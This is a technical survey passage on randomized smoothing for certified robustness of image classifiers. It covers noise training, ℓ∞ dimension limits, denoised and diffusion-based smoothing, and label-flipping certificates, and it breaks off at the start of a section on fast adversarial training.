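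But an attacker may be able to force abstentions. Within the radius, A is guaranteed to remain the most likely class, but near the edge its share may be barely above one half. The votes in PREDICT would then split almost evenly, and it would usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, A's share is guaranteed to stay at or above 70% only up to a distance of 0.38, compared with 0.64 for a bare majority.

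### Training on noisy images

A certificate is useful only if the base classifier can recognize images under heavy noise. A network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images. They otherwise trained the network in the standard way, without an attack or a bound in the loss. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched the noise used in the vote, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

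Noise training is still common. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply without it. Another option is to remove the noise before classification, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does with a diffusion model.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, for about three days on four GPUs. They certified 500 images, every hundredth one in the validation set. The table shows certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, with clean accuracy in the second column.

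| Noise σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ. (The paper's summary table gives σ = 0.50 as the best setting for radius 2.0, but this must be a mistake, because radii at that noise level cannot exceed 1.9.)

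These were by far the strongest certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, but they are modest. The classifier certified on 37% of images at radius 1.0 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. The test used only 500 images, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points. The guarantee is much weaker against small changes to every pixel, because these add up to a large ℓ2 length.

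On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the convex relaxation of Wong and colleagues, which can also certify ℓ2 balls. They used three residual networks released by Wong and colleagues, trained for ℓ2 radii of roughly 0.04, 0.14 and 0.56 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. Smoothing with a larger residual network had higher certified accuracy than all three at every radius. Smoothing with the same small architecture as the released networks still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

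The second comparison is more informative because it rules out network size as the explanation. Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty in the relaxation's loss, which had left many filters at zero. A smoothed classifier's base network is trained without this penalty and can use its full capacity. But the comparison slightly favors smoothing, because its certificates hold only with high probability, while Wong and colleagues' certificates are certain.

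The method is slow mainly after training, when it certifies each image. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a single GPU, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, the 500 ImageNet images took about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken 64 days.

Classifying an image without computing a radius takes much less computation, because PREDICT can use far fewer copies. The next table shows Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet with σ = 0.25.

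| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and about 15 seconds with 10,000. The extra copies mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers, so using only 100 loses little. These results are for unaltered images, and an attacker could cause many more abstentions.

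In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) tried to speed up certification by training a second network to predict the vote counts directly from the image. On CIFAR-10, this was almost 600 times faster than drawing 100,000 samples, although collecting the counts to train on took 180 to 190 hours. But the second network sometimes overestimates the radius, and there is no bound on its error, so its output is only an estimate and not a certificate.

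### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Cohen and colleagues suspected there were better ways to train the base classifier than adding noise alone. Four months later, Salman and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, confirmed this by combining smoothing with adversarial training. They kept the certification method and network architectures and changed only the training.

The obvious approach is to run PGD against the base classifier and train on the results. Salman and colleagues found that this gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than their method, because it makes the base classifier robust instead of the smoothed one. Their attack targets the smoothed classifier. Let F(x) be the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximizes

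$$-\log\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[F(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

where the expectation is the average over the noise. Cohen and colleagues' attack had instead maximized the average of −log F. Swapping the average and the logarithm looks minor, but it can lead the attacker to a worse choice. Suppose that one change makes F equal to 0.98 on half of the noisy copies and 0.02 on the other half, while another makes it 0.40 on all of them. The second change does more damage to the smoothed probability, lowering it to 0.40 instead of 0.50. Yet the average of −log F is 1.97 for the first change and only 0.92 for the second, so the older attack would prefer the first.

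Salman and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few noisy copies and reuse the same noise at every step of the attack. They then train the network on one to eight noisy copies of each adversarial example. When they tested trained classifiers, an attack with one noisy copy was weaker than ordinary PGD against the base network. The attack grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128.

The table compares the best certified accuracy from each method at several ℓ2 radii.

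| Data set and radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 38% |

Salman and colleagues certified higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Cohen and colleagues' networks achieved under attack. Pretraining on shrunken ImageNet photographs and adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 81%. The certificates hold even though adversarial training comes with no guarantee of its own, because the smoothing theorem applies however the base classifier was trained.

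CERTIFY also abstained on fewer images, with the share falling from 15.2% to 3.3% for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers at radius 0.5.

Some of the gain came with a loss of clean accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 27% to 46%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 66%, compared with 75% for a network trained on noise alone. Training also took longer. On ImageNet, using four GPUs, Salman and colleagues needed two days to train with noise alone and up to six with the attack.

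## Why smoothing protects poorly against small changes to every pixel

Smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), whose formula does not include the number of pixels. Most research on attacks instead uses ℓ∞ balls, which let the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. Converting the ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius requires dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values, so very little of the guarantee remains for large photographs.

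### Converting the radius

An attacker who changes each of d values by ε makes a change with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate with radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}$$

An ImageNet photograph has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 certifies a change of only 0.33/255 to every value. Stored images change in whole steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ ball this small contains no other stored image. The ℓ2 certificate still covers attacks that concentrate on a few pixels, such as moving one value by almost half its range.

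The table shows the ℓ2 radius needed to certify a given ℓ∞ radius.

| Images | Values | For 1/255 | For 2/255 | For 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which covers a change of just under one brightness step to every pixel value. Even at their highest noise level, σ = 1, the number of samples limits the radius to 3.8, far too small to cover the usual attack, which changes each value by up to 8/255.

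The conversion works well for small images and small changes. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports a smoothed network certified on 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unaltered images. It used noise with σ = 0.12 and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes the network when its outputs for an image and its attacked version differ. Salman and colleagues' smoothed networks reached 60.8%, and Wong and colleagues' convex relaxation reached 53.9%. At 8/255, smoothing does worse than training on interval bounds, which had already reached 32%. The conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 at that size, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images even at a radius of 1.5.

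### Why other kinds of noise do not solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. This proved true for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the earlier Laplace noise with noise drawn uniformly from a cube, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 1 rose from 40% to 49%. But for ℓ∞, three groups independently found limits in early 2020.

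Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that the noise on each pixel value is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ and a continuous range of values. They also assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities. It must therefore hold for every base classifier with those probabilities, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out.

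The classifier uses only the sum of all the pixel values. With two classes, it assigns class A to a noisy image if the sum is at most s higher than for the original image x, and class B otherwise.

1. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d.
2. The threshold s is set so that a share p_A of the noisy copies of x are labeled A. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, shows that s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)).
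3. The attacker adds ε to every value. These changes all point the same way, so the sum rises by εd.
4. Once εd exceeds s, more than half of the noisy copies are labeled B, and the smoothed classifier changes its prediction.

No certificate of this kind can therefore exceed

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

The attacker's effect on the sum grows with d, while the noise grows only with √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist.

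With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, the limit for an ImageNet photograph is 0.74/255. Gaussian noise already gives 0.42/255, so no noise of this type could improve on it by more than a factor of 1.7. The limit is looser when p_A is close to 1, but Kumar and colleagues proved a second limit that stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius even then. It applies to a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise.

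Drawing the noise from a cube works far worse, even though an ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. When the attacker shifts a cube of width 2b by ε along every axis, the fraction that still overlaps the original cube is (1 − ε/2b)^d, which shrinks very quickly as the dimension d grows. A base classifier can assign opposite labels to the two parts outside the overlap. At σ = 0.5, this keeps the certified radius for an ImageNet photograph below 0.003/255, whatever the class probabilities are.

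These limits apply for a given p_A, so a different noise shape could still help if it raised p_A. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network for each shape. At a fixed σ, the shape had almost no effect on p_A.

### Which noise and which certificates the limits cover

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise is independent or symmetric. A certificate that works for every base classifier must also work for one designed to distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of the altered image. The two sets of noisy copies must therefore overlap heavily for every change the attacker can make. An ℓ∞ ball contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular changes, each with an ℓ2 length of at least ε√(d/2), and the noise must be wide enough in all of these directions to hide the changes. Blum and colleagues conclude that the variance of the noise must grow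 in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. They describe dividing the Gaussian radius by √d as "almost an optimal random smoothing approach" for ℓ∞.

Yang and colleagues go further by letting the noise distribution vary with the input. They point out that Blum and colleagues' theorem shows only that the noise must be large, not that classification must fail. Their own theorem adds a minimal accuracy requirement that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can tell their noisy copies apart to a fixed degree. Under that requirement, the certified ℓ∞ radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d as the dimension d grows, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with d.

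The next table compares the results for an ImageNet photograph to be certified at 8/255, with p_A = 0.90 and all the remaining probability on one other class. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, calculated from the papers' formulas.

| Source | Noise covered | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Gaussian | 9.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identical and symmetric for each value | At least 5.4 |
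| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution, the same for every image | At least 0.24 |
| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, even one that varies with the image | No explicit figure |

Noise of 5.4 would make the photograph unrecognizable, so Kumar and colleagues' result rules out independent noise here for practical purposes. Blum and colleagues' minimum is much lower, about the same as the 0.25 that Cohen and colleagues used successfully on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants, so their theorem establishes how the required noise grows with image size but doesn't exclude some unusual distribution that works at 224 by 224 pixels.

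All three limits apply only to certificates that use no information about the base classifier except its class probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved their limit for two classes. It also applies to current methods for many classes, which bound the probabilities of the two most likely classes separately. The paper left open whether a method that treats the classes jointly could do better.

### Larger images can tolerate more noise

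Cohen and colleagues had anticipated the objection about dimension. In their example, a hummingbird is easy to recognize in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with noise of σ = 0.5, but not in a 56 by 56 version with the same noise. If σ can increase with resolution, the certified radius can increase too.

They also proved a version of this. The construction starts with a smoothed classifier for small images and doubles the height and width of its input. A new base classifier averages each two-by-two block of pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the large image can carry noise of 2σ while the old classifier still receives noise of σ. The votes are unchanged and the ℓ2 radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

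This is consistent with the limits, which require the noise to grow with √d. The noise does grow here, and the classifier can tolerate it because neighboring pixels repeat the same information. But it shows that Yang and colleagues' accuracy requirement, which they call very mild, is stricter than image classification needs. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel value, by its full range, are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The theorem requires some base classifier to tell them apart through the noise, though they almost certainly show the same object.

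Experiments on resized images support Cohen and colleagues. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 pixels to 48×48 and 64×64, and raised σ proportionally from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy followed a similar curve at all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues shrank the images to 16×16 and 8×8. At a fixed σ of 0.12, the networks classified noisy images more accurately at higher resolution, and the gain was large enough to offset the factor that depends on d.

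However, enlarging a picture adds pixels without making the task harder. Kumar and colleagues argue that people use high-resolution data mainly for tasks that need the detail. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ, the typical ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many values, so the ℓ∞ radius was smaller by a factor of almost seven.

The certified accuracies from the previous section show the same thing. An ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet. At those radii, Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images but only 9% of ImageNet images, and Salman and colleagues' results also fell sharply. Some of the drop must come from ImageNet having a thousand classes to CIFAR-10's ten, so the comparison overstates the effect of dimension. Still, the extra resolution clearly did not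 let the networks tolerate seven times as much noise.

### Certificates that use more than the class probabilities

These limits all depend on an artificial worst-case base classifier. Measurements that rule out this classifier could allow larger certificates, and several groups have tried to find such measurements.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general framework for certification that also uses the gradient of the smoothed class probability, which shows how fast A's share of the votes changes as the input moves. This share changes fastest in the worst case, where the base classifier is a half-space. If the measured gradient is smaller, the base classifier can't be that half-space.

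*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the largest radius that can be certified from the probability and the gradient together. The improvement is modest, and the paper calls this "a meaningful negative result". In the most favorable case, the gradient is zero and the worst base classifier is a band around x, like the one in the previous section. Even then, the certified radius for p_A = 0.90 rises only from 1.28σ to 1.64σ. The increase is the same for any number of pixels, so the division by √d remains. The number of samples needed to estimate the gradient also grows in proportion to d, though the paper offers a modified form of smoothing to avoid this.

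Kolter worked on another attempt, led by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, which computes many statistical moments of the base classifier's output. Yang and colleagues describe it as 100 times slower than methods that use only the class probability.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most promising theoretical result. The method takes a second vote with noise from another distribution, such as one that omits all vectors longer than some length T. A half-space mislabels some short noise vectors as well as long ones, so the certificate can exclude it if the base classifier labels all the short ones correctly.

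Under that assumption, they proved that the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough images. The √d cancels in the conversion, which leaves an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, or 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5. The proof requires noise whose length varies much more than that of Gaussian noise, and a base classifier that is right on essentially every short noise vector. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet inputs may satisfy the second condition, but no finite sample can confirm it. Even if the classifier labels every sampled vector correctly, the certificate must allow for a small share of errors among the rest, and in their simulations this allowance quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d. With 100,000 samples, the method still certified larger ℓ2 radii than the standard one on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more samples widened the gap.

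### Reducing the number of dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggested compressing images to fewer dimensions before smoothing them. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cited work on projecting inputs to fewer dimensions and on double sampling, but concluded that there had been much theory about the problem and "little work to address the issue itself".

The number of dimensions is also smaller if the attacker controls only part of the input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the network traffic features that an attacker can change directly, and divides the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of those features. With 16 such features out of 100, the divisor would be 4 instead of 10. The certificate does not hold if the attacker can change any other feature. In the standard threat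 model for images, the attacker controls every pixel, so this approach does not help.

Papers on limits to the ℓ2 radius itself can make the problem look worse than it is. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound for any continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. The bound is 5/√d times roughly the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this length grows with √d, so the bound stays at about 5σ for images of any size. Using 100,000 samples already limits the radius to 3.8σ, which is below this bound.

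### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the old certificate and tried to make it more precise or reduce the computation it needs. *Position* (2025), a critical review of certified robustness, still describes the approach based on the two highest class probabilities as the best-performing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) improves the confidence intervals for these probabilities and reports its results as ℓ2 radii. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the probabilities, then calibrates its output so the resulting radii hold with high probability. This reduces the computation needed for sampling, but the radius still depends on p_A in the same way, so the limits from 2020 still apply.

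## Certifying pretrained models and poisoned training labels by smoothing

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognize very noisy images, and most networks in use are not trained to do that. In *Black-box Smoothing* (later renamed *Denoised Smoothing*), Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 directly and could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They raised this to 33% by denoising each noisy copy before the unchanged network classified it.

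### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

A denoiser D is a network that takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. With a fixed classifier f behind it, the smoothed classifier becomes

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(D(x+\eta))=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The denoiser and classifier together form a function from images to classes, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any such function. The defender adds the noise to the incoming image, which may already contain an adversarial change, and then runs the denoiser. Knowing the denoiser's weights therefore doesn't help an attacker within the certified radius.

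Earlier defenses also filtered images before classification, and attackers broke them. Those filters had to remove the adversarial change, whereas this denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it removes the noise poorly, the vote becomes less decisive and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid.

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to minimize the squared difference between its output and the clean image. Salman and colleagues got better certificates from a second objective, which they call stability:

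$$L_{\text{stability}}=\mathbb E\big[\,\text{cross-entropy}\big(F(D(x+\eta)),\,f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here F gives the classifier's output probabilities, and f(x) is the label it assigns to the clean image. The loss is low when denoising preserves that label, whether or not the label is correct, so training needs no human labels. Denoisers trained this way leave strange artifacts, but the classifier classifies the denoised images correctly more often. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which certifies a network's internal features instead of its labels, still trains a small denoiser with a similar pair of losses.

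Computing the gradient of the stability loss requires the classifier's weights. When the defender can only submit images and see the predicted labels, Salman and colleagues train the denoiser using other networks as stand-ins for the classifier. The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, labels only | Denoiser, full access | Network trained on noise |
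|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Access to the classifier's weights made little difference. A network trained on noise did much better than either version on ImageNet but only slightly better on CIFAR-10, where it certified 45% at radius 0.5, compared with 41%. The gap may be smaller on CIFAR-10 partly because it was practical to train the denoiser there with the stability loss from the start, for 600 passes through the data. On ImageNet the denoiser was trained for reconstruction first and then fine-tuned for stability.

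The method's main advantage is that the classifier can belong to someone else. In *Denoised smoothing*, a post for Microsoft, Salman expected it to be most useful to people who cannot train a classifier, such as customers of online image recognition services. The method did not save much computation. The ImageNet denoiser took about nine hours to train on four GPUs, plus 42 hours of fine-tuning with the ResNet-50, and each noise level needed its own denoiser. Cohen and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images in about three days.

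### Certifying commercial image recognition services

Salman and colleagues tested this on four such services, from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and the researchers took the top label as the prediction. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with noise of σ = 0.25, so testing each denoiser took 10,000 queries per service.

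On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one. Those fine-tuned for stability generally did best, although they had been trained using only ResNets. The budget of 100 copies limited the experiment more than the method did, because it capped the certified radius at 1.5σ, or about 0.38.

Such a certificate also assumes that the service's behavior does not change. If the provider replaces the model, votes from the old model are not evidence about the new one.

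### Diffusion models as denoisers

Better denoisers were already available from image generation. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and Tramèr, both known for breaking defenses, worked with Kolter, Rice, Mingjie Sun and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham to build a defense from models that anyone could download.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture of a clean image x and Gaussian noise ε,

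$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

and learns to recover the clean image. The time step t sets the proportions, with a_t falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε instead, which contains the whole image plus noise. Multiplying it by √a_t gives the right amount of image, and the amount of noise is also right if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so noise of σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 and a_t must be ½. On one common schedule, this is about halfway through the time steps. The base classifier then works as follows:

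1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Find the time step that matches σ and multiply the noisy image by √a_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once at that time step to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

CERTIFY repeats this for thousands of noisy copies and counts the votes as before.

Running the model only once is unusual, because a diffusion model takes hundreds or thousands of steps to generate a picture. Each step estimates the clean image and then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before. Running every step gives sharper pictures, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model replaces it with invented detail. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognized these blurry images more often than the sharper ones, and a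 single step also takes far less computation.

They also investigated why a diffusion model used in this simple way beats a purpose-built denoiser. On CIFAR-10, they trained several diffusion models on different ranges of noise and tested each on images with noise of σ = 0.5. An off-the-shelf classifier correctly classified 60% of the denoised images when the diffusion model was trained on that noise level alone, 68% when it was trained on three levels, and 72% when it was trained on the full range. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a separate denoiser for each level.

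For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier. By comparison, a ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%, up from 67% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier.

Part of this improvement came from BEiT's training on images outside ImageNet rather than from the diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues separated the two effects on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, they reached a certified accuracy of 55.7% with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% with a larger one pretrained on other images. Denoised smoothing had reached 41%, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 did not depend on extra data.

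### Certificates against flipped training labels

An attacker can also corrupt the data before training, for example by marking spam as legitimate in the data a mail filter learns from. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and can flip up to r training labels, choosing different ones for each test input. Their certificate shows that no such choice of labels would have changed the prediction for a particular input.

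The smoothing theorem does not require the base function to be a trained classifier, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a base function that trains a classifier and then labels the test input. This function takes the list of training labels as its input, and the noise flips each label independently with probability q. The smoothed prediction is the label the function returns most often over all these noisy training sets.

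Let p be the winner's share of the vote in a problem with two classes. If an attacker changes r labels, the distribution of noisy training sets shifts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, grows by the same amount for every changed label. Rosenfeld and colleagues combined this with a general smoothing guarantee and found that the prediction cannot change as long as

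$$r\;\le\;\frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The vote has to be extremely one-sided. With q = 0.1, a 99% share is too low to certify one flipped label, and a 99.9999% share certifies three. Establishing a 99.9999% share by sampling, with 99.9% confidence, would take about seven million training runs that all led to the same prediction. A more precise calculation certifies about twice as many flips for a given p, but it requires much more computation.

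Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid all the retraining by restricting what the classifier can learn. A fixed network, trained without the suspect labels, turns each image into a list of features. Only a linear classifier on top of these features learns from the labels, by least squares. If X holds the features of the training inputs, h those of the test input, and λ is a constant that keeps the solution stable, the prediction is

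$$\text{score}=w^{\top}y,\qquad w=X\big(X^{\top}X+\lambda I\big)^{-1}h$$

where y is the list of labels, each 0 or 1, and a score of at least ½ means class 1. The weights w do not depend on the labels. Retraining on a new set of labels therefore amounts to recomputing a weighted sum, and most of the work in finding w is the same for every test input.

The same formula makes sampling unnecessary. Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent terms, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability that such a sum falls on the wrong side of ½. For any t > 0,

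$$P\big(w^{\top}y\le\tfrac12\big)\;\le\;e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb E\big[e^{-t\,w_i y_i}\big]$$

Each factor is an average over two cases, flipped or not flipped, and finding the best t is an easy one-variable optimization. The resulting guarantee is certain, unlike CERTIFY's.

The main test was Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish from ImageNet. The features came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with every dog and fish removed. For an undefended classifier, an attacker could change more than 99% of the test predictions with at most 23 flipped labels each. With q = 0.0001, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified correct predictions on 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips. By the formula above, this requires 1 − p to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by sampling. They needed high-precision arithmetic to compute it, and the computation soon became too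 slow as q decreased.

The certificates cover a smaller share of the labels on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The features came from a network trained without labels. Certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set, and fell to the level of guessing after 427 flips. Accuracy on clean data also fell on some tasks. For telling handwritten ones from sevens, it was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended classifier.

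Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the defense also covers attacks that alter training images but not their labels, since either way the features no longer match the label. The proof does not support this, because altering an image changes X and therefore the weights w, which the certificate assumes are fixed. For the same reason, the defense gives no protection if the attacker can influence the network that computes the features.

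### Sampling cost and radius on ImageNet

No comparable formula describes how a deep network's output responds to noisy pixels, so certificates for images still rely on sampling, and each sample takes more computation with a larger model. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies per second, so the 100,000 copies needed for each certificate took about two minutes. Cohen and colleagues had needed 15 seconds per certificate on an older GPU.

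On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. They report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. One certificate takes about four hours if that figure is per copy, or about eight minutes if it is per batch. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 processed ten times as many copies in under two minutes.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification almost ten times as fast on ordinary hardware and up to 494 times as fast on small devices like the Raspberry Pi, which cannot run many copies in parallel. Such a shortcut preserves the guarantee only if it accounts for the approximation error.

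Larger models helped much less at larger radii. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the figures that Carlini and colleagues collected.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best method before diffusion denoisers | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
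| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues write that they beat all earlier methods up to radius 2, but in their own table an earlier method is slightly ahead starting at radius 1.5. At radius 3, their system is barely better than the 2019 classifier, which had a far smaller network.

They suspect that under very heavy noise even a single denoising step adds content that wasn't in the original, sometimes from the wrong class. The small number of samples probably hurts as well. With σ = 1 and the usual confidence level, a certificate at radius 3 allows only 3 of 10,000 copies to be classified differently, but about 100 of 100,000.

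More computation per copy can help with heavy noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that takes several steps without adding fresh noise. A standard classifier then recognized 54% of the denoised images instead of 36%, but each copy required 35 runs of the diffusion model. *DensePure* (2022) runs the full denoising process several times for each input and takes a vote, and *DiffSmooth* (2023) proposes a compromise that needs less computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which used the same diffusion model and classifier as Carlini and colleagues, found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

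*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy yet on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes, but the classifier once again needs special training. The diffusion model estimates the noise in an image, and the system subtracts that estimate. Any error stays in the picture, multiplied by σ, so at high noise levels the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To address this, Hedayatnia and colleagues use a procedure like PGD to find the noise that, after denoising, misleads the classifier most, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

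## Fast adversarial training and its sudden failures

Fast adversarial training is a form of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had made standard, but it needs less computation. It gives no certificate, and almost all the evidence that it works is that strong attacks fail against the finished network. In January 2020, Wong and colleagues showed in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that a single FGSM step is enough to train a robust network if the step starts from a random point in the norm ball. Most researchers had given up on FGSM training because PGD easily broke the resulting networks. With the random start, six minutes of training on CIFAR-10 produced a network with 45% accuracy under PGD. But with a slightly larger step or radius, the network can lose its robustness within a single pass through the training images.

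### One step from a random start

Training against seven-step PGD takes eight gradient computations per batch of images, seven to build the attack and one to update the weights. Wong and colleagues need only two. For each batch, their algorithm does the following:

1. Add a random change to every pixel value, drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε.
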